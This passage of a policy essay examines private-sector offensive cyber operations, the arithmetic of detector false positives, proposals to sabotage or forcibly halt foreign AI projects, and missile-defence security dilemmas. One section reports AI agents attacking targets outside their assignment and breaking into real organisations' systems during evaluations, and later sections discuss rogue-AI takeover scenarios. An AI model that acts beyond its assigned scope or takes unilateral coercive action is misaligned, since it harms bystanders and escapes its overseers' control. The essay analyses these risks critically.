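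The programme's directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write its operating procedures. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said in August that the memorandum lacked key details that would "make or break the effort". Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect the firms. The government does not appear to have published the procedures since, or to have announced any operation under the programme. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that no operation has taken place, because the companies' surveillance operations are secret by design. The directors must report on the programme to two White House officials, not to the public, by 8 February 2027.

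### Arguments over the programme, and the problem of attribution

Supporters point to the scale of cybercrime, which cost American consumers over $20.8 billion in 2025 in reported losses alone, according to the White House figure in eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*. Many of the criminals live in countries that will not arrest them. Private companies also hold most of the world's online infrastructure, as Cooley notes, so they may see an attack before any government does. And officials with access to secret intelligence must agree to a target before a company in the programme can act against it.

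The value of that agreement depends on accurate attribution. To attribute an attack, a defender has to work out which machine sent it, who controls the machine, and whether that person takes orders from a government. The hospital company can usually answer the first question from its own records. The second is harder because criminals hide behind other people's computers, and the third may have no clear answer.

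In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting hackers who broke into Yahoo. According to prosecutors, one of the hackers also committed separate break-ins for his own profit. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) uses this case to show how hard it is to classify Russian hackers as either criminal or state. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House, says working out a group's exact relationship with the Russian government "is often impossible".

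The White House has dealt with this by setting a presumption. Under it, a gang that sometimes works for the FSB but mostly robs hospitals is an eligible target, because it is not "wholly" under a government's direction. This helps officials decide faster, but it doesn't change how Moscow would react to an attack on a group it sometimes employs.

Daniel sees an opportunity in the same uncertainty. If the United States attacked a known gang, Russia would have to either accept the damage to the gang or object and risk admitting its ties to it. But he warns that the United States would have to choose its targets carefully, because the consequences would be much greater if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, also thinks that uncertainty about Russia should not stop the United States from acting, but he expects companies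 working with an incomplete picture to "get it wrong some of the time".

Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, told Defense One that participating firms could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became known. The law firm Steptoe says in *Private Sector Hackers* that badly calibrated operations could escalate joint attacks by hostile governments and criminals, which could also hit companies outside the programme. A hospital that had nothing to do with an American operation might then be attacked in retaliation.

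It is also unclear who would be liable for an honest mistake. Suppose the company follows an approved plan exactly, but the intelligence is wrong and the dentist loses his records. The memorandum contains no promise of immunity or indemnity for the company. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) warns firms not to count on immunity. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer when Defense One's reporter asked who would be responsible for a misidentified target.

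The way the government pays the firms could make such mistakes more common. A company that earned a fee for every server it disabled would have a reason to find more servers. A fixed annual fee would remove that reason, and a deduction for every bystander it hit would encourage it to be careful. The requirement that firms disclose their commercial contracts to the programme should help officials spot conflicts of interest.

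Fair Observer's case against the programme is broader and less well supported. The article predicts an arms race and an era without accountability, and notes that China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law only 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum. China could hardly have drafted the revision, its first since 2010, in 16 days, so the American programme probably didn't cause it. The complaint about accountability is stronger, because a foreign owner cannot use the memorandum to bring a claim against the United States. Japan's 2025 law on disabling attackers' servers at least requires approval from an independent body.

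### How a good detector can hit mostly innocent machines

Even without hidden sponsors and secret intelligence, a defender would make mistakes, and he would make many more of them than his detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose that the hospital company's AI examines 1,000,000 machines, of which 1,000 are hostile, meaning that they are taking part in attacks. The AI catches 99% of the hostile machines and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

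- It flags 990 of the 1,000 hostile machines.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 innocent machines.
- It flags 10,980 machines in all, and 9,990 ÷ 10,980 is about 91%.

If a detector scans a million machines, 1,000 of them hostile, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly, about nine in ten of the machines it flags will be innocent, because innocent machines far outnumber hostile ones. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent machines, it will flag about 100 of them along with 990 hostile ones, so about 9% of its targets will be innocent. To reduce that share to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent machine in 100,000.

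A second check would help a great deal if it made different mistakes. If a human analyst also wrongly condemned 1% of innocent machines, independently of the AI, then both would condemn only 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of those machines. But an analyst who looks at the same misleading log as the AI will probably make the same mistake, and the analyst may also be tired by the time they reach the ten-thousandth case.

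The company would do even better to look at fewer machines. Suppose it considers only the 2,000 addresses that appear to have attacked a member hospital in the past hour. Half are hostile, and the rest belong to researchers or to people whose addresses the attackers have faked. The first detector, with its 1% error rate, would flag 990 hostile machines and 10 innocent ones, so only 1% of its targets would be innocent. This is a good argument for responding only to attacks under way rather than letting an AI search the whole internet for machines that look dangerous.

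The figures so far count the stranger's router as a correct target because it is attacking the hospital. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 hostile machines belong to owners like him. The detector would flag 792 of these and the 10 innocent machines, so 802 of its 1,000 targets would belong to people who had attacked nobody. A better detector would barely change that number. The company can only choose an action that the owners could easily live with, and a mistaken block that lasts an hour is much easier to live with than a mistaken deletion.

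### Agents that leave their assignment

Perfect detection would not be enough if the AI then acted on machines outside its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested for this with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests in simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to catch dangerous activity) switched off, so the rates can't predict how often a well-guarded agent would stray while protecting a hospital's computers.

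On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Misconfigured tests are partly human failures, but a security company can misconfigure a patrol just as easily. In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

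Even if an agent left its assignment on only one patrol in 10,000, a company that patrolled 40 hospitals every night would run 14,600 patrols a year and should expect this to happen once or twice. On one of those patrols, the agent might act on the dentist's server.

The memorandum's duty to stop begins only when a company discovers that it has gone too far. An agent could be in thousands of computers before anybody read its logs. A company in the programme would therefore need a separate system to watch the agent, and a limit on how many outside machines the agent may touch before a person checks its work. With a limit of ten, an agent using the first detector on the million machines would touch about nine innocent ones before it had to stop, whereas without a limit it could touch all 9,990.

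## Stopping someone else's AI project in the name of defence

In act E, the hospital company disables a foreign data centre because it fears what the AI inside might do. It has in mind a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, which pursues aims that nobody meant to give it. The company already patches its own servers and patrols its members' networks, so its case for disabling the data centre depends on the premise that even good defences could not contain such a system.

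### Whether good defences would be enough

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler claims that a well-prepared world need not fear a takeover by superintelligent agents, even hostile ones. He expects companies to automate AI research piece by piece, which would give people very capable services for design, planning and security before anyone built a superintelligent agent with goals of its own. People could use those services to prepare unopposed, and an agent that appeared later would face defenders with similar skills and far more computers.

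Drexler borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a "superpower" is relative. An AI that could break into any computer in use today would have a superpower now, but not in a world whose defenders had used equally good AI to rebuild their computers. He points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security.

His preparations have four parts. First, AI systems would compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers. Second, people would install the winning defences before they needed them. The third part is continuous surveillance of what untrustworthy people and machines can physically do, and the fourth is security measures that work regardless of those actors' intentions.

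The last two parts go well beyond hardening, because they involve watching other people and limiting what they can build. Drexler admits that crude measures might require "strong interventions or stringent constraints on actors' physical resources", though he expects well-designed ones to be milder. He also sets aside the politics of putting them in place and calls his account an abstract sketch. Even this optimistic case therefore needs more than the air filters and secure software of Buterin's d/acc. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes superintelligent detectors that notice rogue agents and planners that work out how to get rid of them, which usually means interfering with somebody's computer.

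Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not expect a quiet period for preparation. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he predicts that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He thinks that if the leaders refrain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people in every area, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops everywhere.

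Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first builds powerful AI must use it for a pivotal act that prevents others from building theirs. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other developer. His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.

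His evidence is partly that nobody he knows has managed to name a weak act that would work. Only a small community has searched, so this is suggestive but not conclusive. The dispute with Drexler depends more on whether people can get powerful help from AI before they build something they cannot control. That would give defenders their head start. Otherwise, the defence is as dangerous as what it defends against.

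*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written by MIRI staff, gives three further reasons for doubting defence. They argue that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, will always be cheaper to use than to defend against, and that even where defence wins eventually, attacks may be possible before the defences are ready. It may one day be possible to harden every important computer, for example, but AI will probably be able to attack them before anyone has finished. Finally, they think it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would bring at least one new technology too dangerous to defend against, such as advanced nanotechnology or new ways of manipulating people.

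The second reason has the best support so far, because Anthropic's Mythos found flaws much faster than people could patch them. The third is mostly a guess about inventions that do not exist. Lohn found no single answer for cyberspace, which is a reason to avoid confidence either way about computers, but that finding doesn't settle the question for germs.

The first rogue AIs may also be weaker than the ones Yudkowsky describes. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI might rebel early, with little chance of success, because it expects its developers to replace it within months. It might also misjudge its strength, or want something much smaller than control of the world. Good defences could defeat such an AI, and governments would learn from the attempt. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* similarly argues that the odds in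 a contest between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making society more resilient may be easier than making every AI safe.

The same forum post, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, points out that an AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law, since the owners would be liable for what it did. This limits how far good AIs can stop bad ones. The hospital company's AI might detect a rogue system in the foreign data centre but have no right to enter. The obstacle is more legal than technical, and a legislature can remove it by allowing certain kinds of entry, as courts already do for the FBI.

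Hardening might fail against the most capable systems, but that alone does not justify act E. The company would also have to show that disabling one data centre makes hospitals safer. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By the same reasoning, if the company destroyed the world's leading project, it would gain only the time the runner-up needed to catch up.

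Scher and colleagues also rely on the view, which they say many experts hold, that future AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They are right that this risk would be intolerable. But the figure covers all future AI, and the company is aiming at one building. If ten projects contributed equally to the risk, the one in that building would account for about one percentage point, and its owners could rebuild.

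### The AI immune system

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that the world has to change course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he objects to a single laboratory bringing the change about. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether they would one day turn on him.

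Critch offers an "AI immune system" as a simplified example of what many institutions could do together. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure. A network of emitters would use electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics, to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. Critch wants different companies and states to design and build the emitters and install them in their own territories, which he calls a pivotal process. He thinks this would be safer because the world would change piece by piece and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden unilateral move. He acknowledges that the coordination would be very difficult and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would work.

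Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence Critch imagined against countries that refused monitoring. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, because vague descriptions make them sound gentler than they are.

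The questions are hostile, and Critch had proposed no drones. But anyone who works through the plan has to answer most of them:

| Step | What somebody has to do | Who may not have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the internet | Repair or replace billions of devices | Owners who want to keep their old ones |
| Look for rogue AI | Monitor what other people's computers are doing | The people who use those computers |
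| Judge a machine | Decide what counts as appearing rogue | Owners of machines judged wrongly |
| Emit the pulse | Destroy electronics within range | The owner and perhaps the neighbours |
| Deal with a country that refuses | Leave a gap, apply pressure, or act across its border | Its government and people |

The first step is mostly hardening, but by the fourth, someone is using force on the owner of a machine, who may be a victim of the rogue AI and not know it is there. If the owner's legislature has approved the system, the people running it can claim the kind of authority a fire brigade has to break down a door. They are still coercing the owner, but under laws he can help to change.

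The last step is different, because no vote in one country binds another. Critch prefers many institutions, but this avoids coercion between states only if every state takes part. If a rogue AI can do its damage from anywhere, a single country without emitters defeats the purpose, so the members have a strong reason to put pressure on it. The plan would then start as a voluntary division of labour and end with an ultimatum. Critch could accept the gap instead, but he would lose some of the protection that made the plan attractive.

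A commenter who works on secure hardware and software objected on more practical grounds that a non-nuclear pulse emitter would probably still need an explosive warhead, so the plan amounted to a system that launched missiles at computers. He asked how often it would make mistakes, and what a system in the United States would do if it detected an apparent rogue AI in Russia or China. He also doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any behaviour a detector could look for. In his own design, a person would review each alert before anything happened, but he accepted that an attacker might forge an alert that could fool the reviewer.

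Another commenter described a bind that any such detector would face. An imprecise detector shuts down innocent machines if it acts quickly and lets rogue AIs escape if it acts slowly. A precise detector will fall behind new kinds of AI if nobody updates it, but the updates give an attacker a way in. The bind is worse for an emitter than for a system that only blocks traffic, because nobody can restore a burnt-out computer.

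Some of Yudkowsky's allies replied that Critch was using "safer" too narrowly. One compared him to the American regulators who restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which made harm from a faulty test less likely but led to far more harm from a shortage of tests. Similarly, a laboratory that waited for dozens of governments might do no damage itself but act too late. This commenter suggested a less destructive act that would still involve intervening in other people's projects. AI would help create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers' brains, and these copies would monitor AI projects around the world and step in before any became dangerous.

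Another participant thought that the two sides disagreed about how change happens. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually can believe that many small steps will add up, while someone who expects a sudden jump that will probably end in disaster will accept a drastic act. This seems right, so the argument over coercion is partly about forecasts.

A group around the Foresight Institute had proposed something similar to Critch's system, mainly to defend against nanotechnology. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, takes up Drexler's older idea of an "active shield" made of many machines that watch for attacks and watch each other. To prevent abuse, the design would be open for anyone to inspect, every country would switch it on at the same time, and the machines would reveal nothing to people unless someone set off a trigger agreed in advance.

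Nobody would own the shield, but it would still have power over people. Peterson and colleagues write that it would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force" and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. Decentralising the shield addresses the worry that one person might misuse it, but does not help someone who never wanted to live under it and would have nobody to appeal to.

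### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposals so far would create a permanent system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that states already have a simpler way to restrain each other, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

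A state that builds a superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and then corrupt its training runs through insiders or hackers. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotage is easier than protection, because data centres are large, hard to hide and expensive to bury, and that a state that expects sabotage will not race.

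*Superintelligence Strategy* describes states deterring each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. To make this deterrence more stable, it recommends that governments agree on which acts would count as escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a suspicious project is harmless.

A state's warning that it will sabotage a rival's AI project is a threat in Nozick's sense, because the normal course of events does not include foreign agents wrecking a country's computers. Wertheimer's test for coercion also requires that the threat violate the target's rights, which depends on whether a state is entitled to build a superintelligence at all. Each side threatens the other, so neither is simply the coercer, but smaller countries would live with the results of these threats without being able to make any themselves.

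"Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is obvious, whereas a rival's progress in AI is hard to see, and nobody can be sure that sabotage would do more than delay it. For example, the Stuxnet virus destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

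Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also objected in 2025 that MAIM would require a state to strike before anyone had attacked it, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. They argued that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about "intelligence recursion", when AI systems improve AI with little human help. David Abecassis of MIRI, who later helped draft the institute's treaty, thought that rivals might notice this too late to respond, and that states would therefore need clearer limits that a project would reach earlier.

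In "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that states have often deterred each other without exact red lines, and that large AI projects are hard to keep secret from foreign intelligence services. They argued that rivals would have reasons to interfere with a dangerous project whether or not anyone named the practice, so it is better to discuss the rules openly than to discover them in a crisis.

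That reply is persuasive about whether states will consider sabotage. It is weaker on whether the threat would make anyone stop. A state that cares only about its expected gain will hold back if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

A state deciding whether to build superintelligence has to consider how likely its rivals are to notice the project and stop it, what it loses if they do, and what it gains if they don't. Suppose it would gain 100 from superintelligence and lose 10 if the project were wrecked. It will hold back only if the chance of being stopped is above 100 ÷ 110, or about 91%, and no intelligence service can promise that. If its rivals threaten a war in which it would lose 100, a chance of just over 50% is enough, but war is a much greater threat than sabotage.

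The value of the prize also depends on what the state believes about AI. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would mean a loss of 80, the project is worth only 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10. Sabotage that inflicts a loss of 10 would then deter it at any probability above 50%. By this reckoning, a government could achieve as much by convincing its rival that superintelligence is dangerous as by threatening war, and the first would not coerce anyone.

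The history of preventive strikes gives defenders another reason to be cautious. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it had begun operating. Israel claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the raid led Iraq to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme. If a rival destroyed a state's data centre, that state might likewise build the next one underground and stop talking to inspectors.

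### Protective Actions

MIRI drafted a treaty in November 2025 to replace mutual threats with rules. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The coalition would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

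That ban on research is the most surprising part, but without it the rest would gradually fail. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A limit of 16 chips would then have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would start with warehouses and end up inspecting people's homes, which the drafters call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather impose on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the research, through interviews, job monitoring, and penalties.

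Enforcement begins with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If those fail, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project through measures that include hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying equipment by military force. Article XII calls these measures Protective Actions and presents them as self-defence, on the ground that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

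The article includes safeguards against abuse. A state may act only on credible evidence, must keep its response necessary and proportionate, and must explain publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to treat such an action as a provocation.

A government that signs this treaty and then secretly trains a forbidden model has broken its word, and it knew the penalty when it signed. That makes force against it easier to justify than any action proposed under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). However, a state can normally withdraw its permission for others to use force on its territory, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo did with Uganda.

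Article XII also covers states that never signed. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent, and members can't set aside the UN Charter's ban on force by agreeing among themselves. On Roscini's reading of the law, members could not claim self-defence against an attack that was merely possible. They would need the Security Council to treat the project as a threat to peace, which would require its other permanent members to agree or at least abstain.

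The drafters expect to need force rarely because they think nearly every state would join. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and might also get security guarantees and access to computing centres. The offer resembles the help that Nozick thought a protection agency owed to the people it restrained. But the two leading powers would initially control the council that runs the agreement, which the drafters justify by citing "underlying geopolitical realities". They also allow lighter monitoring of sensitive military data centres, and admit that others may think this unfair. A poor country might reasonably ask why it should trust rules that the two strongest competitors wrote and enforce.

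The drafters concede other costs, including lost benefits from AI, a risk that officials will leak secrets, and new tools for authoritarian governments. They think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, since a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty yet. Their account of when force would be legitimate is more careful than rival accounts, but its only justification for using force against a state that refuses to join and has attacked nobody is that the danger is great enough.

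### What danger, and whose fault

A defender who stops someone else's AI project might be responding to an attack under way, an imminent attack, or one that may never come. It also matters whether the target has done anything wrong. The proposals differ on both points and in how openly they describe the force involved.

| Proposal | Danger it answers | Has the target done wrong? | How its authors describe it |
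|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's security services | Mostly possible future attacks | Most people under surveillance have not | Security measures, possibly with "strong interventions" |
| Active shield | Attacks under way or at an early stage | Yes, if it attacks; a malfunctioning machine's owner may not have | An "effective monopoly of force" |
| Burning all GPUs | A possible future one | Almost none of the owners | Frightening, and not something Yudkowsky advocates |
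| AI immune system | An AI that already appears rogue | Often not, if the AI is on a stranger's machine | A shared process, safer than a single act |
| MAIM | A project that may soon succeed | It has broken no rule, unless states agree on one | Deterrence through preventive sabotage |
| Protective Actions | A project that may become dangerous | Members yes; outsiders only if the project itself is a wrong | Enforcement and self-defence |
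| Act E | A possible future one | Nothing that the company can show | Defence |

Peterson and her co-authors are the most direct about what their plan involves, which is a monopoly of force, the usual definition of a state. Yudkowsky is almost as direct about his example. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang openly discuss bombing data centres but call the whole arrangement deterrence. Critch writes that a single laboratory would violate property and borders, and describes his own alternative in terms of cooperation.

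Someone could argue that the builders of a superintelligence are always at fault because they endanger people who never agreed to it, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he hits no one. A participant in the discussion of *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* made the related claim that other countries probably should regard AGI as an act of aggression if they understand how large an advantage it gives whoever deploys it first.

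The comparison with the driver works if the builders know, or should know, the danger and go ahead anyway. It is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree about how likely disaster is, so the builders may honestly believe they are being careful. The claim about power is too broad by itself. Countries gain advantages over each other through better ships, factories and medicines, and if every such advantage were aggression, any state that fell behind could claim a right to attack the leader.

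People also differ in how much they are at fault. The owners of the data centre may be reckless, but the nurses in the same city did not choose the project, and they would suffer if the company's malware spread or the local power station went down. Denning and Strawser would ask whether the company could foresee those effects. It probably couldn't, because it has never seen inside the building.

The hospital company therefore has a poor case for act E. The attack it fears may never come, nobody else has checked its evidence, and the project's owners have broken no rule that they accepted. Success might give the company only a few months before another project caught up. If the foreign government blamed the company's own country, the hospitals might be caught in a conflict.

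The company still has the right to block the data centre's addresses from its members' networks, prepare its hospitals to work offline, and take what it knows to its government, which can ask the foreign government to inspect the site. If the AI does break into a hospital, the company can cut the connection at once and give the authorities evidence of an actual attack, which it doesn't have now.

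## National shields that other states see as a threat

In act F, a government extends the hospital company's service to the whole country. The AI watches domestic networks, blocks incoming attacks and never enters a foreign computer. A neighbouring state could still object if it had counted on answering an invasion by shutting down the invader's power grid. The service leaves the neighbour's computers and weapons untouched, but the neighbour can no longer use them for that purpose. Nuclear powers have made the same complaint about missile defence since the 1960s.

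### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of the problem in political science, argues that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but the navy Britain needed before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Germany's trade and colonies were therefore at Britain's mercy whatever Britain intended, and Jervis calls the fleet "an important instrument of coercion". The British noticed only the danger to themselves. Their foreign secretary told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

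Good intentions don't solve the security dilemma, because leaders can change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Jervis thinks its severity depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attacking or defending is easier.

A fort is easy to recognise as defensive because it cannot move. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack even though they look defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. To judge whether attack or defence has the advantage, Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If it can spend less, each side can answer the other's purchases with smaller ones, and the arms race dies down.

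| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell defence from offence | Peaceful states have to arm and act like aggressors; Europe before 1914 came close to this | A milder dilemma, which Jervis thinks fits most of history |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can arm without alarming each other, but aggression may still pay | The safest case: an aggressor gives itself away and would probably fail |

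A national cyber shield is hard to place in this table. The same AI can often both repair and exploit a flaw, so a foreign government cannot easily tell a defensive team from an offensive one. It is also unclear whether AI will favour attack or defence. How threatening a shield is also depends on what it covers. Protecting hospitals only stops attacks that a rival had no right to make, but protecting the army or the power grid may take away the rival's ability to retaliate.

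Even a fort can threaten a distant country. Jervis cites Churchill's report that the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. The forts did not endanger anyone in France, but they left Germany freer to threaten Czechoslovakia.

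### When defending cities looks like preparing to attack

Nuclear weapons reverse what usually counts as offensive and defensive. If neither side can protect its cities, each can deter the other by threatening to retaliate. Jervis therefore counts missiles aimed at cities as defensive, as long as they are useful only for retaliation, and defences around cities as offensive, because a state whose people were safe from retaliation could try to change the status quo by force.

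Suppose a state's shield stops 90% of the missiles that reach it, and the state could destroy 90 of a rival's 100 missiles on the ground by striking first.

| | Rival fires all 100 | Rival fires the 10 that survive a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 100 land | 10 land |
| Shield stops 90% | 10 land | 1 lands |

If the rival thinks ten missiles landing is enough to deter anybody, then without the shield it can still deter after being attacked, because its ten surviving missiles would all land. With the shield, it can land ten only by firing before it is hit. If the shield's owner starts a war, it can now expect one missile to land instead of ten. If each missile has an independent 10% chance of getting through, there is about a 35% chance that none of the ten survivors does (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The rival's planners have to consider this even if the owner never has.

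The shield gives its owner less reason to strike first in a panic. If war looks certain, striking first spares the owner 90 hits without a shield and only nine with one. But the shield also makes a war of choice more tempting, and it gives the rival more reason to panic, since the rival may have to launch on a warning that turns out to be false.

The rival can also build more missiles. If the shield's owner can destroy at most 90 on the ground, the rival needs another 90 to land ten again. If the owner can destroy 90% of however many there are, the rival needs 1,000 in total. A salvo of all 1,000 would get 100 missiles through the shield, as many as the owner faced before building it.

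The United States and the Soviet Union tried to avoid this race with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They gave up nationwide defences and allowed each other two local sites, which they cut to one in 1974. The Soviet Union protected Moscow, while the United States protected missile silos in North Dakota but shut that site down within months of it becoming fully operational. Jervis notes that some arms controllers of the period opposed defending cities but favoured defending silos, because a state with safe silos can always retaliate and has no need to fire early.

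Either side could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice, and the United States did so in June 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty stopped his government from defending Americans against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia. In 2018 he presented new weapons as Russia's answer to it, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around American defences. The United States then had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop Russia's arsenal, and Putin was weeks away from an election. The episode shows that a small shield can give a rival a reason, or an excuse, to build new weapons.

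### Golden Dome

President Trump's order of January 2025 called for much more than those 44 interceptors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), it called for a defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes Russia and China. The programme became known as Golden Dome.

In September 2026 Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first stage, in which the Pentagon would connect mostly existing systems by 2028 to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready, such as directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could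 be little more than the interceptors in Alaska, some shorter-range batteries, and extra protection for Washington and for Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces. By Jervis's reasoning, much of this should not worry other states, because protecting the people who would order retaliation is like protecting missile silos.

The programme is far from finished. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon wanted an initial capability by summer 2028 and had tested the command system several times, though it had released few details. Senators had offered $9.4 billion of the $17.1 billion the Pentagon wanted in one-time funding. Guetlein puts the total cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully met Trump's order. The most controversial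 part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. The companies competing to build them must pass four tests, and Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* says the Pentagon will decide on production only after the last.

AI's role in Golden Dome is still mostly planned. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for it in command and control. In La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, says the design is open so that it can incorporate AI, and a general at the North American air defence command wants a network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds. The first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial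 Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

If the plan succeeds, AI could make the security dilemma worse. Jervis says states usually get some warning of an attack because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. A rival can count interceptors by satellite but cannot see a software update that raises their hit rate from 50% to 90%, so it will probably plan for an effective shield.

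In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called the programme deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking absolute security at others' expense. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder. He called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States but said it made talks on strategic stability necessary. China has more reason to worry than Russia, since it has far fewer warheads. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that Chinese strategists rely on an idea of stability in which both sides stay vulnerable even though one is stronger.

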